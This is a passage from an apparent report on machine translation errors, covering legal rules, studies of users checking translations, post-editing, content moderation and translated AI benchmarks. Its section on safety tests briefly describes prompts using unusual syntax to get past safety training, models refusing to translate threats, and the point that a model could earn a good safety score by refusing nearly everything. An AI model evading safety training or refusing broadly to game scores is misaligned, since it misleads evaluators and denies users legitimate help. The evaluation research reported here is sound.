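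However, Title VI has become harder to enforce. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on unintentional discrimination from its Title VI rules, months before HHS did the same. A court that adopts a poor translation system to save money may not intend to discriminate, so it may no longer violate those rules. Section 1557's human-review rule covers health care, not courts or police.

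### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their developers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine asylum applications or assess the reliability of evidence, and helping judges interpret facts and law, but it doesn't include translation as a use of its own.

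A translation system that helps officials examine an asylum application could still fall within one of the listed uses. But Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of such a task, on the grounds that the output has very little potential to affect the later assessment.

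That reasoning works for a program that translates a file's cover letter so a clerk can send the file to the right office, but it applies poorly to an asylum seeker's written statement. In the Pashto case, the judge based the decision on an apparent contradiction that came from the translation of an early document.

The recital doesn't define "initial documents" or mention live interpreting at an interview. A developer that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons, and the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A tool that also compared an applicant's statements and flagged contradictions would be much harder to describe as preparatory, because it would be helping to assess the evidence.

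The high-risk duties for asylum, policing and courts cover systems used by authorities or on their behalf, so they wouldn't apply if an applicant in an EU country translated a letter with ChatGPT, as the witness did in the British case. For criminal cases, a separate 2010 directive requires interpretation and translation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, whether a person or a machine provides it.

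The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including those in asylum, policing and courts, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

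## Can users and reviewers catch the errors?

A person who relies on a machine translation usually can't read one of the two languages. For example, when a doctor gives a patient a leaflet translated from English into Chinese, the doctor may understand only the English text and the patient only the Chinese. The patient may notice a sentence that makes no sense, but neither can compare the two texts. Some aids help people like the doctor reject bad translations, but in experiments people using them still approved many bad ones. People who correct machine drafts also miss errors and sometimes add new ones.

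*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) compared how bilingual and non-bilingual people used imperfect translations in everyday situations. The non-bilingual people relied on the translations too much because they had no way to judge them and didn't know what else to do, not because they felt sure of them. After seeing the effects of the errors, they reconsidered how much to rely on machine translation in future.

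### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give particular Google translations to a Chinese-speaking patient. The researchers took the 28 source sentences from six real discharge instructions, favoring complex sentences and words with several meanings. Bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

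Each physician first decided without help, then went through the same sentences again with one of two aids. Thirty saw an automatic quality estimate, which labeled each translation as consistent with the source's meaning, keeping most of it, or keeping only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate turned its own Chinese back into English.

The main score added points for right decisions and subtracted them for wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100, and one who guessed would score about 0. Quality estimates raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, the average barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6.

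Back-translation worked much better, however, on the sentences with riskier errors. The table shows how many physicians in each group made the right decision on four of those sentences.

| English sentence | Risk to the patient | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A statement that surgeons had drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
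| An instruction to start two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| An epilepsy diagnosis with three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The labels explain much of the difference. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, the quality estimator gave two its best label and five its middle one. A physician who reads that a translation keeps most of the meaning may reasonably hand it over. The epilepsy sentence got the worst label, and most of the group rejected it.

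The back-translation group did worse on the adequate translations, perhaps because awkward English made good Chinese look faulty. The physicians also trusted back-translation less. They rated their confidence in using their system in a clinic at an average of 1.6 out of 5 for back-translation and 2.6 for the quality estimates. A hospital that followed its doctors' preference would therefore choose the quality estimates, even though they let more dangerous errors through.

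### Four kinds of help

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar test with 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbor. Bilingual annotators had classed ten of the 20 translations as safe and ten as needing review. Those needing review were human translations into which GPT-4o had inserted an error.

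Each participant decided once without help and again with one of four aids. The first two columns of figures show the share of correct decisions before and after the help. The last two split the "after" figure into safe translations that participants approved and unsafe ones they held back.

| Help | Before | After | Safe ones approved | Unsafe ones held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted by xCOMET | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
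| Short explanation by Llama 3 | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Table of questions and answers | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% |

Without help, participants held back 51% of the unsafe translations, about the same as chance. With the best aid they held back 69%, so they would still have shared about three in ten. The highlights, which appeared on Spanish text the participants couldn't read, made no statistically significant difference.

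The explanations led participants to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for back-translation and 8% for the question table. Participants still rated all three aids equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

### Asking questions about the translation

The question tables came from a method that the same researchers describe in *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second program discards any that don't follow from it. A model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong.

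Suppose a system translates "Do not take more than two tablets a day" as "No tome más de doce comprimidos al día", which comes back as "Do not take more than twelve tablets a day". The table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the limit apply to? | Tablets | Tablets | 1.0 |
| What is the most you can take in a day? | Two tablets | Twelve tablets | 0.5 |

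AskQE can also turn the answers into a score. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two answers to question $i$, $D$ is their similarity and there are $N$ questions, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(a_i, b_i),$$

which here gives (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A person reading the table would see the sixfold overdose at once, but 0.75 looks like a fairly good result.

The average score for artificial errors was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for changes of meaning. The gap was much smaller for real errors that professionals had marked in medical translations. Translations with a critical error averaged 0.69, and those with nothing worse than a neutral remark averaged 0.74.

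Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions on these medical translations by having a program accept or reject each one based on its score. AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' judgments 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a score measuring the back-translation's similarity to the source and 63.8% for xCOMET. AskQE had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". A change from "pain" to "severe pain" in a discharge leaflet can determine whether a patient returns to the hospital.

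### How back-translation misleads

Back-translation would have revealed the mistranslated question in the Kansas traffic stop, where "Can I search the car?" came back as "Can I find the car?" The following invented examples show how back-translation can fail.

| English | Spanish | Back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Hold your kidney medicine. | Sostenga su medicina para los riñones. | Hold your kidney medicine. |
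| She should take one tablet. | Debe tomar un comprimido. | You should take one tablet. |

In the first example, the doctor wants the patient to stop taking the medicine for now, but the Spanish tells the patient to hold it in their hand. The back-translation still matches the original exactly. In the second example, the Spanish is correct if the previous sentence was about the patient's daughter. "Debe" can mean "she should" or "you should", so the back-translation suggests an error that isn't there.

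Ki and colleagues argue that a high-quality system is unlikely to hide an error and will at worst add one, which makes the user too cautious. That is probably true of a wrong number or a missing "not", but even a perfect system would hide the error in the case of "hold", because "hold" is the right English for "sostenga".

A system can also hide errors during back-translation, because it writes likely English and may turn a garbled sentence into a sensible one. The risk is probably greatest for languages with little text online, since models usually translate out of these languages better than into them. If the user asks a chatbot for the back-translation in the same conversation, the model may simply repeat the original English, which is still in the prompt.

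A back-translation that looks correct can give users false confidence. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people wrote hotel booking messages in a language they didn't speak. Back-translation made them much more confident but didn't improve the translations.

### When serious errors are rare

Half of the translations in Ki and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. The share is usually much lower in ordinary use, so a higher proportion of the same detector's warnings would be false alarms.

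Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences contain a serious error, and a detector finds 70% of them but also flags 10% of the good sentences. It raises 14 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{14}{14 + 98} = 12.5\%,$$

and the detector misses six errors. The table shows the same detector with other error rates.

| Serious errors in 1,000 sentences | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Errors missed |
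|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 87.5% | 150 |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 99.5 | 3.4% | 1.5 |

As translation improves, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false, so users have more reason to ignore them. If 20 of every 1,000 sentences contained a serious error, a 30-sentence leaflet would get more than three alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, about 97% of leaflets would have at least one, so a hospital that sent every flagged leaflet to a reviewer would send nearly all of them. The detector is still somewhat informative, because only 0.7% of unflagged sentences contain a serious error, compared with 2% of all sentences.

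Detectors that try to mark exactly where errors are do much worse than this example. Lavie and colleagues compared such systems with human annotators on translations from 2025, giving half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity. The system with the best overall score, a version of Gemma 3 trained for the task, found 11% of the text that people had marked as wrong, and 28% of what it marked was correct. A system built on OpenAI's reasoning models found 20%, but 10% of what it marked was correct. For a second human annotator, both figures were just under 50%.

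People also struggle to agree on rare failures. In Russian, where translations with human scores below 10 out of 100 were much rarer than in Egyptian Arabic, a second annotator identified them with an F1 of only 13%, compared with 16% for the best automatic systems.

### What human post-editors miss

A reviewer who reads both languages can compare the texts but may still overlook errors in a fluent draft. In the trial of Error Span Annotation, annotators looking for errors failed to mark many of the random words the researchers had inserted.

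In a study of post-editing published in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026), Mihalache and Varela Salinas had 20 translation students correct ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a German text about inflation. Of 132 annotated passages, 67 contained errors from ChatGPT, 28 contained errors introduced by the students, and 37 were acceptable rewordings. The students caused almost three in ten of the errors. They tended to trust fluent sentences with subtly wrong meanings, but also rewrote sentences that were already acceptable.

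Marking suspected errors for post-editors doesn't clearly help. Van Tellingen and colleagues, in the same proceedings, gave professional English-to-Dutch translators highlights and suggested corrections from an automatic post-editor. The translators liked the suggestions, but worked no faster and produced no better translations than without them. In *QE4PE* (2025), English-to-Italian post-editors who saw highlights made more than twice as many edits as those who didn't, whichever method had produced the highlights. Many of these edits were outside the highlighted words. The study's English-to-Dutch group didn't respond this way.

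Time pressure probably makes post-editors miss more errors, but none of these experiments tested the same people with more and less time. The closest evidence comes from Brewster and colleagues' hospital study, in which quickly corrected Somali drafts were less complete than fresh translations. But the cause could have been the quick correction, the poor quality of the original drafts, or both.

Results are mixed on whether correcting a machine draft produces better translations than translating from scratch. Brewster and colleagues found corrected drafts at least as good overall in six languages, but fresh human translation ranked above post-editing in the 2026 WMT results. For literature, starting from a machine draft may not save effort. Dorst, Nas and Zeven found that literary post-editors changed one in three of the machine's metaphors and considered the job more work than translating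 from scratch.

### Automatic post-editing

A language model can also correct the draft. In a 2025 task that Lavie and colleagues describe, eight systems tried to improve 6,000 translations, and CometKiwi scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two systems raised the average score, by 0.020 and 0.003. The best one used the draft's quality score to choose a language model, which translated the source again instead of editing the draft.

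Another system, told to correct only errors, lowered the average score by 0.006. Its score rose by 0.027 in Icelandic but fell by 0.019 in Russian. Lavie and colleagues note that automatic post-editing generally helps more when the draft is weak. No human evaluators scored the corrections, so the small differences are uncertain.

Models also tend to rewrite text that was already correct. Kanojia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to post-edit the translations they had selected for their machine-made references. With their first two prompts, it changed more than 99% of the documents, often heavily. By an automatic check, the unedited translations preserved 86% of the source's key details and the edited versions 83% to 84%. The researchers also tried a stricter prompt, asking for as few changes as possible and warning that the quality scores were unreliable. The model still changed more than 98%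 of the documents, but the edited versions preserved 91% of the details.

The strict prompt also fixed nearly every translation that was in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues concluded that automatic post-editing was useful for repairing known failures but not for revising every translation. They used it in only 29 of their 3,277 final translations.

Repeated revision can make translations worse. Shen and colleagues had language models debate English-to-Japanese and Japanese-to-English translations. Most of the gains came in the early rounds, and later rounds often reintroduced errors into good translations.

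Models can make unnecessary changes even to human translations. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) tested ten versions of openly available models on post-editing such translations. MetricX scores got worse for eight of the ten in German and seven in Spanish, but better for eight in Chinese. MetricX can give the weaker of two good translations a better score, so the small score changes in German and Spanish suggest that the editing brought little benefit but don't prove that it did harm.

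*Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) tests a more cautious method, in which one step lists the errors and a second corrects only those. No model was best in both of the languages tested. Gemma 3 4B had the highest average COMET score in Chinese, but in German it gained the least of any model, and its output scored lower on CometKiwi than the unedited draft. Any error that the first step misses will also remain in the final text, because the second step changes only what was flagged.

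### Choosing the level of review

Few organizations seem to have a policy on which translations need checking. Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez surveyed charities, community groups and local authorities in England's West Midlands. Use of machine translation was widespread and informal, and policies were rare even where staff knew the risks. In Finland, about half of the public-service workers who answered a survey by Ilkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen used machine translation at least once a week, sometimes when dealing with the public. The respondents weren't a representative sample.

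The evidence supports a rough grading of machine translation uses by how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to notice it in time, but no experiment has established the exact boundaries between grades.

| Use | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading foreign news or reviews, or finding which documents to translate properly | None | The reader can get a better translation before acting on it. |
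| Simple exchanges, such as asking where a room is | None, with an interpreter available if the talk becomes serious | The listener can ask again. |
| Urgent public warnings | Test the system and its standard phrases in advance | Nobody has time to check each message. |
| Discharge instructions or benefit letters in a well-supported language | A bilingual reviewer compares every sentence with the source | Drafts are usually good, but the recipient can't detect a wrong dose or deadline. |
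| The same texts in a poorly supported language, such as Dinka | A professional translates from the start | Much of the draft may be invented. |
| Asylum statements, court evidence, contracts and consent forms | A professional translates from the start and a second person checks | One word can decide the outcome, and a post-editor may accept it because it reads well. |

Hospital instructions in Somali are a borderline case, because the unedited drafts are unsafe but linguists have corrected such drafts to a good overall standard. Correcting a draft is reasonable if the reviewer has time to check for missing text. For critical texts, US health care rules require the reviewer to be a qualified translator, so a bilingual colleague may not be enough.

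Reviewers should compare the translation with the source instead of just reading it for sense. They should check doses, dates, names and negations separately, because a sentence can read fluently even when one of them is wrong. It is worth having a second professional check the most serious texts, because professionals make mistakes too, as they did in the Seattle hospital leaflets.

When no bilingual reviewer is available, a back-translation from a different system can give the sender a reason not to send a translation. But a back-translation that looks correct doesn't show that the translation is safe to send, since the mistranslated instruction to "hold" the kidney medicine would pass that check.

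## How do translation errors affect content moderation and the testing of AI models?

Machine translations are sometimes used to make other decisions without anyone checking the translation itself. Social media companies use translated posts to decide what to remove, and AI developers use translated exam questions to measure how well a model works in Hindi or Swahili. A translation error can therefore make an acceptable post appear to break the rules, or make a model appear worse at Hindi than it is.

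### Translated posts

On July 15, 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had died the day before. Instagram automatically translated the post to say that Siddaramaiah himself had "passed away", according to Orie, in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologized, blamed an error in its translation model and said it had fixed the problem. Karnataka's government asked the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliably more accurate, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025).

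That Friday, CNN (2025) found that the new translation still seemed wrong. The first version had attached the death to the wrong person. In the new one, the actress "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects", which attached the tribute to her instead of the person who paid it.

Millions of people knew that the chief minister was alive, so this error came to light quickly. Errors in most users' posts are harder to catch, because fewer people know the truth and users rarely see their own posts in translation. 404 Media's *Instagram ‘Sincerely Apologizes’ For Inserting ‘Terrorist’ Into Palestinian Bio Translations* describes an earlier case, in which some users' profiles contained the word "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". Instagram's English translation added that "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". A moderator who read only the English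 could have taken this for support of terrorism, much as Israeli police took a mistranslated greeting for a threat in 2017.

### Translating before classifying

Platforms have too many posts for people to review, so they use classifiers, programs that score each post for abuse or other violations. For a language without its own classifier, a company can use a multilingual model or translate the posts into English and run an English classifier.

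*Lost in Translation* (2023), by Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, examined multilingual models. These models apply word associations and grammar learned from languages with plenty of text, especially English, to languages with less. They gave companies a cheap way to extend automated moderation to more languages. But Nicholas and Bhatia argued that the models also carried over English speakers' assumptions, which is a serious weakness when a word's offensiveness depends on local context.

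In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Meta researchers tested translating text into English before checking it for toxicity, using posts and comments in 17 languages. They measured how reliably each method scored toxic posts higher than harmless ones. Translation beat the available classifiers in 13 of 16 languages when those classifiers had not been trained on similar posts, but in only three of seven languages when they had.

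The figure of 13 slightly overstates the advantage of translation, because the researchers compared the best result from each approach and translation offered more combinations of systems. When they used one fixed classifier with and without translation, translation still gave better results in 12 of the 16.

Translating posts into English helped more in languages with more text online and better translation systems, so it offers less to the speakers who most need help. It could still be better than judging the originals. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, did better on English translations than on the original posts in six of seven lower-resource languages. The study didn't test the strongest current models, which might judge the original posts better.

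Refusals and softened translations are a particular problem for moderation. If a model refuses to translate a threat, the classifier receives an apology, which it will probably score as harmless. If the model replaces the threat with a milder phrase, the post also passes. Training Llama specifically for translation made it refuse less often and improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones.

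Developers also translate the labeled examples used to train moderation models. An insult may become an ordinary word in translation but keep its "toxic" label, which teaches the model to flag the ordinary word. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced a moderation tool for 17 languages, checked for this problem with 50 examples in each of 16 languages. Three people rated each translation and gave safety labels to both the original and the translated text to check whether the label still applied after translation.

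### How a mistranslated question changes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Most are in English, and developers usually translate them to test models in other languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and found that 56% of the datasets' language versions were translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, note that some leading developers report multilingual ability using only translated versions of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

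A small translation error can invalidate such a question. One English math problem asks how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English and "5 times less" in German. A model that solves the German problem correctly is marked wrong because the answer key still matches the English version.

Suppose a model would answer 90% of a test's 1,000 questions correctly in English and 87% in Hindi if every translation were accurate. Now suppose that 5% of the Hindi questions are broken and that the model gets only 20% of those right, by luck. Its Hindi score is

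$$0.95 \times 87 + 0.05 \times 20 = 83.65.$$

The measured gap between the languages is 6.35 points, but the real gap is 3, so more than half of the measured gap comes from the translation.

In general, if a share $b$ of the questions is broken, and a model gets a share $a$ of the sound questions right and a share $g$ of the broken ones, its score falls by $b(a - g)$. The same broken questions would lower the score of a weaker model that would have scored 50% by only 1.5 points. Translation errors therefore lower scores most for models that get nearly all the sound questions right.

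Translation errors can also raise a model's score. The question "The largest organ of the human body is the ___" has the options skin, liver, brain and lung. If the Spanish version ends in "es la ___", only "piel" ("skin") fits, because the other three words are masculine. A model that knows Spanish grammar but no anatomy would get it right.

### What studies of translated tests have found

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school math problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. The two German errors above come from this set. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower on the French problems than on the English ones. The researchers then corrected the questions and the program that reads the final number from a model's reply.

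| Version of the test | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 |
| Better reading of answers | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| Corrected questions as well | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

More than half of the gap came from marking errors. The original marking program read "2.000", a common European way to write two thousand, as 2. It also failed to match Bengali digits with the answer key, which was the main reason Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after the corrections.

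The correction method may make the remaining gap look too small. Peter and colleagues mainly retranslated or reworded questions that most strong models had failed, and repeated this until models could solve them. This fixes bad translations but can also make a question easier. It can also miss errors that don't lower the score. One translation changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday", but most models guessed the intended day, and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the question. They also note that the test is now too easy to rule out language gaps on harder material.

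Machine-translated tests have similar problems on a larger scale. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepL translations of three benchmarks into 20 official EU languages. In a Danish science question, a car's stopping distance became its stopping time. In French, the "Wrong" in a question about morality became "Faux", which means factually false.

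The team had GPT-5.2 mark errors in 651 translated questions and compared the marks with the answers of eight models. About 63% of those answers were to questions with at least one marked error. After allowing for whether the model had solved the English version, an error lowered its chance of a correct answer by 6.8 points. The average loss was therefore about

$$0.63 \times 6.8 \approx 4.3 \text{ points}.$$

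This is a correlation, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to understand. The errors GPT-5.2 marked matched those marked by professional translators only moderately well, but the team got similar estimates when other models marked the errors.

The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues estimated their scores without the errors. This may be because the errors lower the models' scores by similar amounts. In the Hindi example, a second model that would have scored 80% without the errors would score 77%, so it would still trail the first by a similar margin. A translated test can show which of two models is better in Hindi even if it understates how good both are.

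*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work by Agrawal and colleagues on XNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Inconsistent translations lowered models' scores by up to 10 points, mostly in low-resource languages. For Icelandic, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found clear differences in quality between tests that people wrote or translated and tests that machines produced, especially when nobody had checked the machine output.

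### The languages nobody tests

The choice of languages can distort results in the opposite direction. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) used machine translation to extend existing tests to nearly 200 languages. *Gold vs. Translation* reports their finding that scores on machine-translated tests broadly followed scores on human-translated ones, though how closely depended on the task and the model. It also reports their finding that the low-resource languages researchers usually test overstated performance in low-resource languages in general.

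The second finding concerns which languages are sampled, not how well the questions are translated. Languages with many speakers, a standard spelling and researchers working on them are more likely to get human-made tests, and they probably also have more text for models to learn from. If a model would score 70% in Swahili and 35% in Dinka, but tests exist only in Swahili, its developer may report 70% as its performance in "low-resource African languages".

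Translation errors lower a model's score in a tested language, and the choice of languages makes the tested ones a poor guide to the rest. These effects don't cancel out in any predictable way. The 2026 audit found that 36% of the languages covered appear in only one benchmark, and that low-resource languages have tests for one to three types of task, compared with 14 for high-resource ones.

### Translated safety tests

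Safety tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Translation errors are harder to interpret in these tests because they can raise or lower the measured rate.

Translation errors can make a model seem safer or less safe than it is. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in some language, and a test translates 100 harmful requests from English into that language. The translation system softens ten into harmless questions, which the model answers. The model also complies with 18 of the other 90. The measured compliance rate is 18% if the scoring program checks whether each answer is harmful, but 28% if it counts every answer as a failure because the English request was harmful. A garbled translation can also make a model seem safe, since the model can't comply with a harmful request it doesn't understand.

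In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated a set of harmful prompts and tested them on three large models. The models complied much more often in Indian languages, especially when the prompts used unusual syntax designed to get around safety training. Translation left some types of harm almost intact but distorted or removed others. A higher compliance rate in Hindi could therefore result from weaker safety training in Hindi, a change in the request during translation, or both. Shukla and colleagues call translated tests a necessary but insufficient first step.

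Even an accurately translated prompt may test the wrong thing. For example, a request for help deceiving the US tax agency is still about the US when translated into Tamil. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated prompts with versions adapted to local culture and finds that the adapted ones expose failures the translations miss. It also pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, because a model could otherwise get a good safety score by refusing nearly everything.

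Government testers now involve speakers of each language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries tested two models in ten languages. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and human annotators checked an AI model's scoring. Kenya's team annotated the Swahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures. In the follow-up, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), native speakers also validated the translations.

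### When the alternative is no test

Without machine translation, most languages would realistically have no test. A flawed translated test can still reveal a large problem. If a model scores 90% in English and 45% in Amharic, a translation loss of 5 or even 10 points doesn't change the conclusion that it works badly in Amharic. But the same test can't show that a 3-point gap is real, because translation errors alone could cause it. The case for machine-translated tests is weakest for languages such as Dinka, where much of the translated text may have no basis in the original.

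Some material also shouldn't be machine-translated without a person involved. Kocmi and colleagues first tried to translate puzzles from a linguistics competition automatically, but the puzzles contain many single words with no context, such as "roast", which can be a noun or a verb, so they used the competition's own translations instead. For another part of their test, language models adapted questions to 19 more combinations of language and script. The team discarded any version that differed too much from Google Translate's, in case a model had answered the question instead of translating it, and then had people review the rest.

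Speakers can save time by starting with the questions that a strong model gets wrong. In the Hindi example, the model fails about 164 of the 1,000 questions, and these include 40 of the 50 broken ones. A correction in one language can also apply to others. An audit in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, examined tasks that an agent had failed in both English and another language. It found translation defects in 9.9% of them, and one faulty task accounted for defects in five languages. But reviewers who check only failures will correct the errors that lower scores and miss those that raise them, so they should also read a random sample of the questions the model got right.
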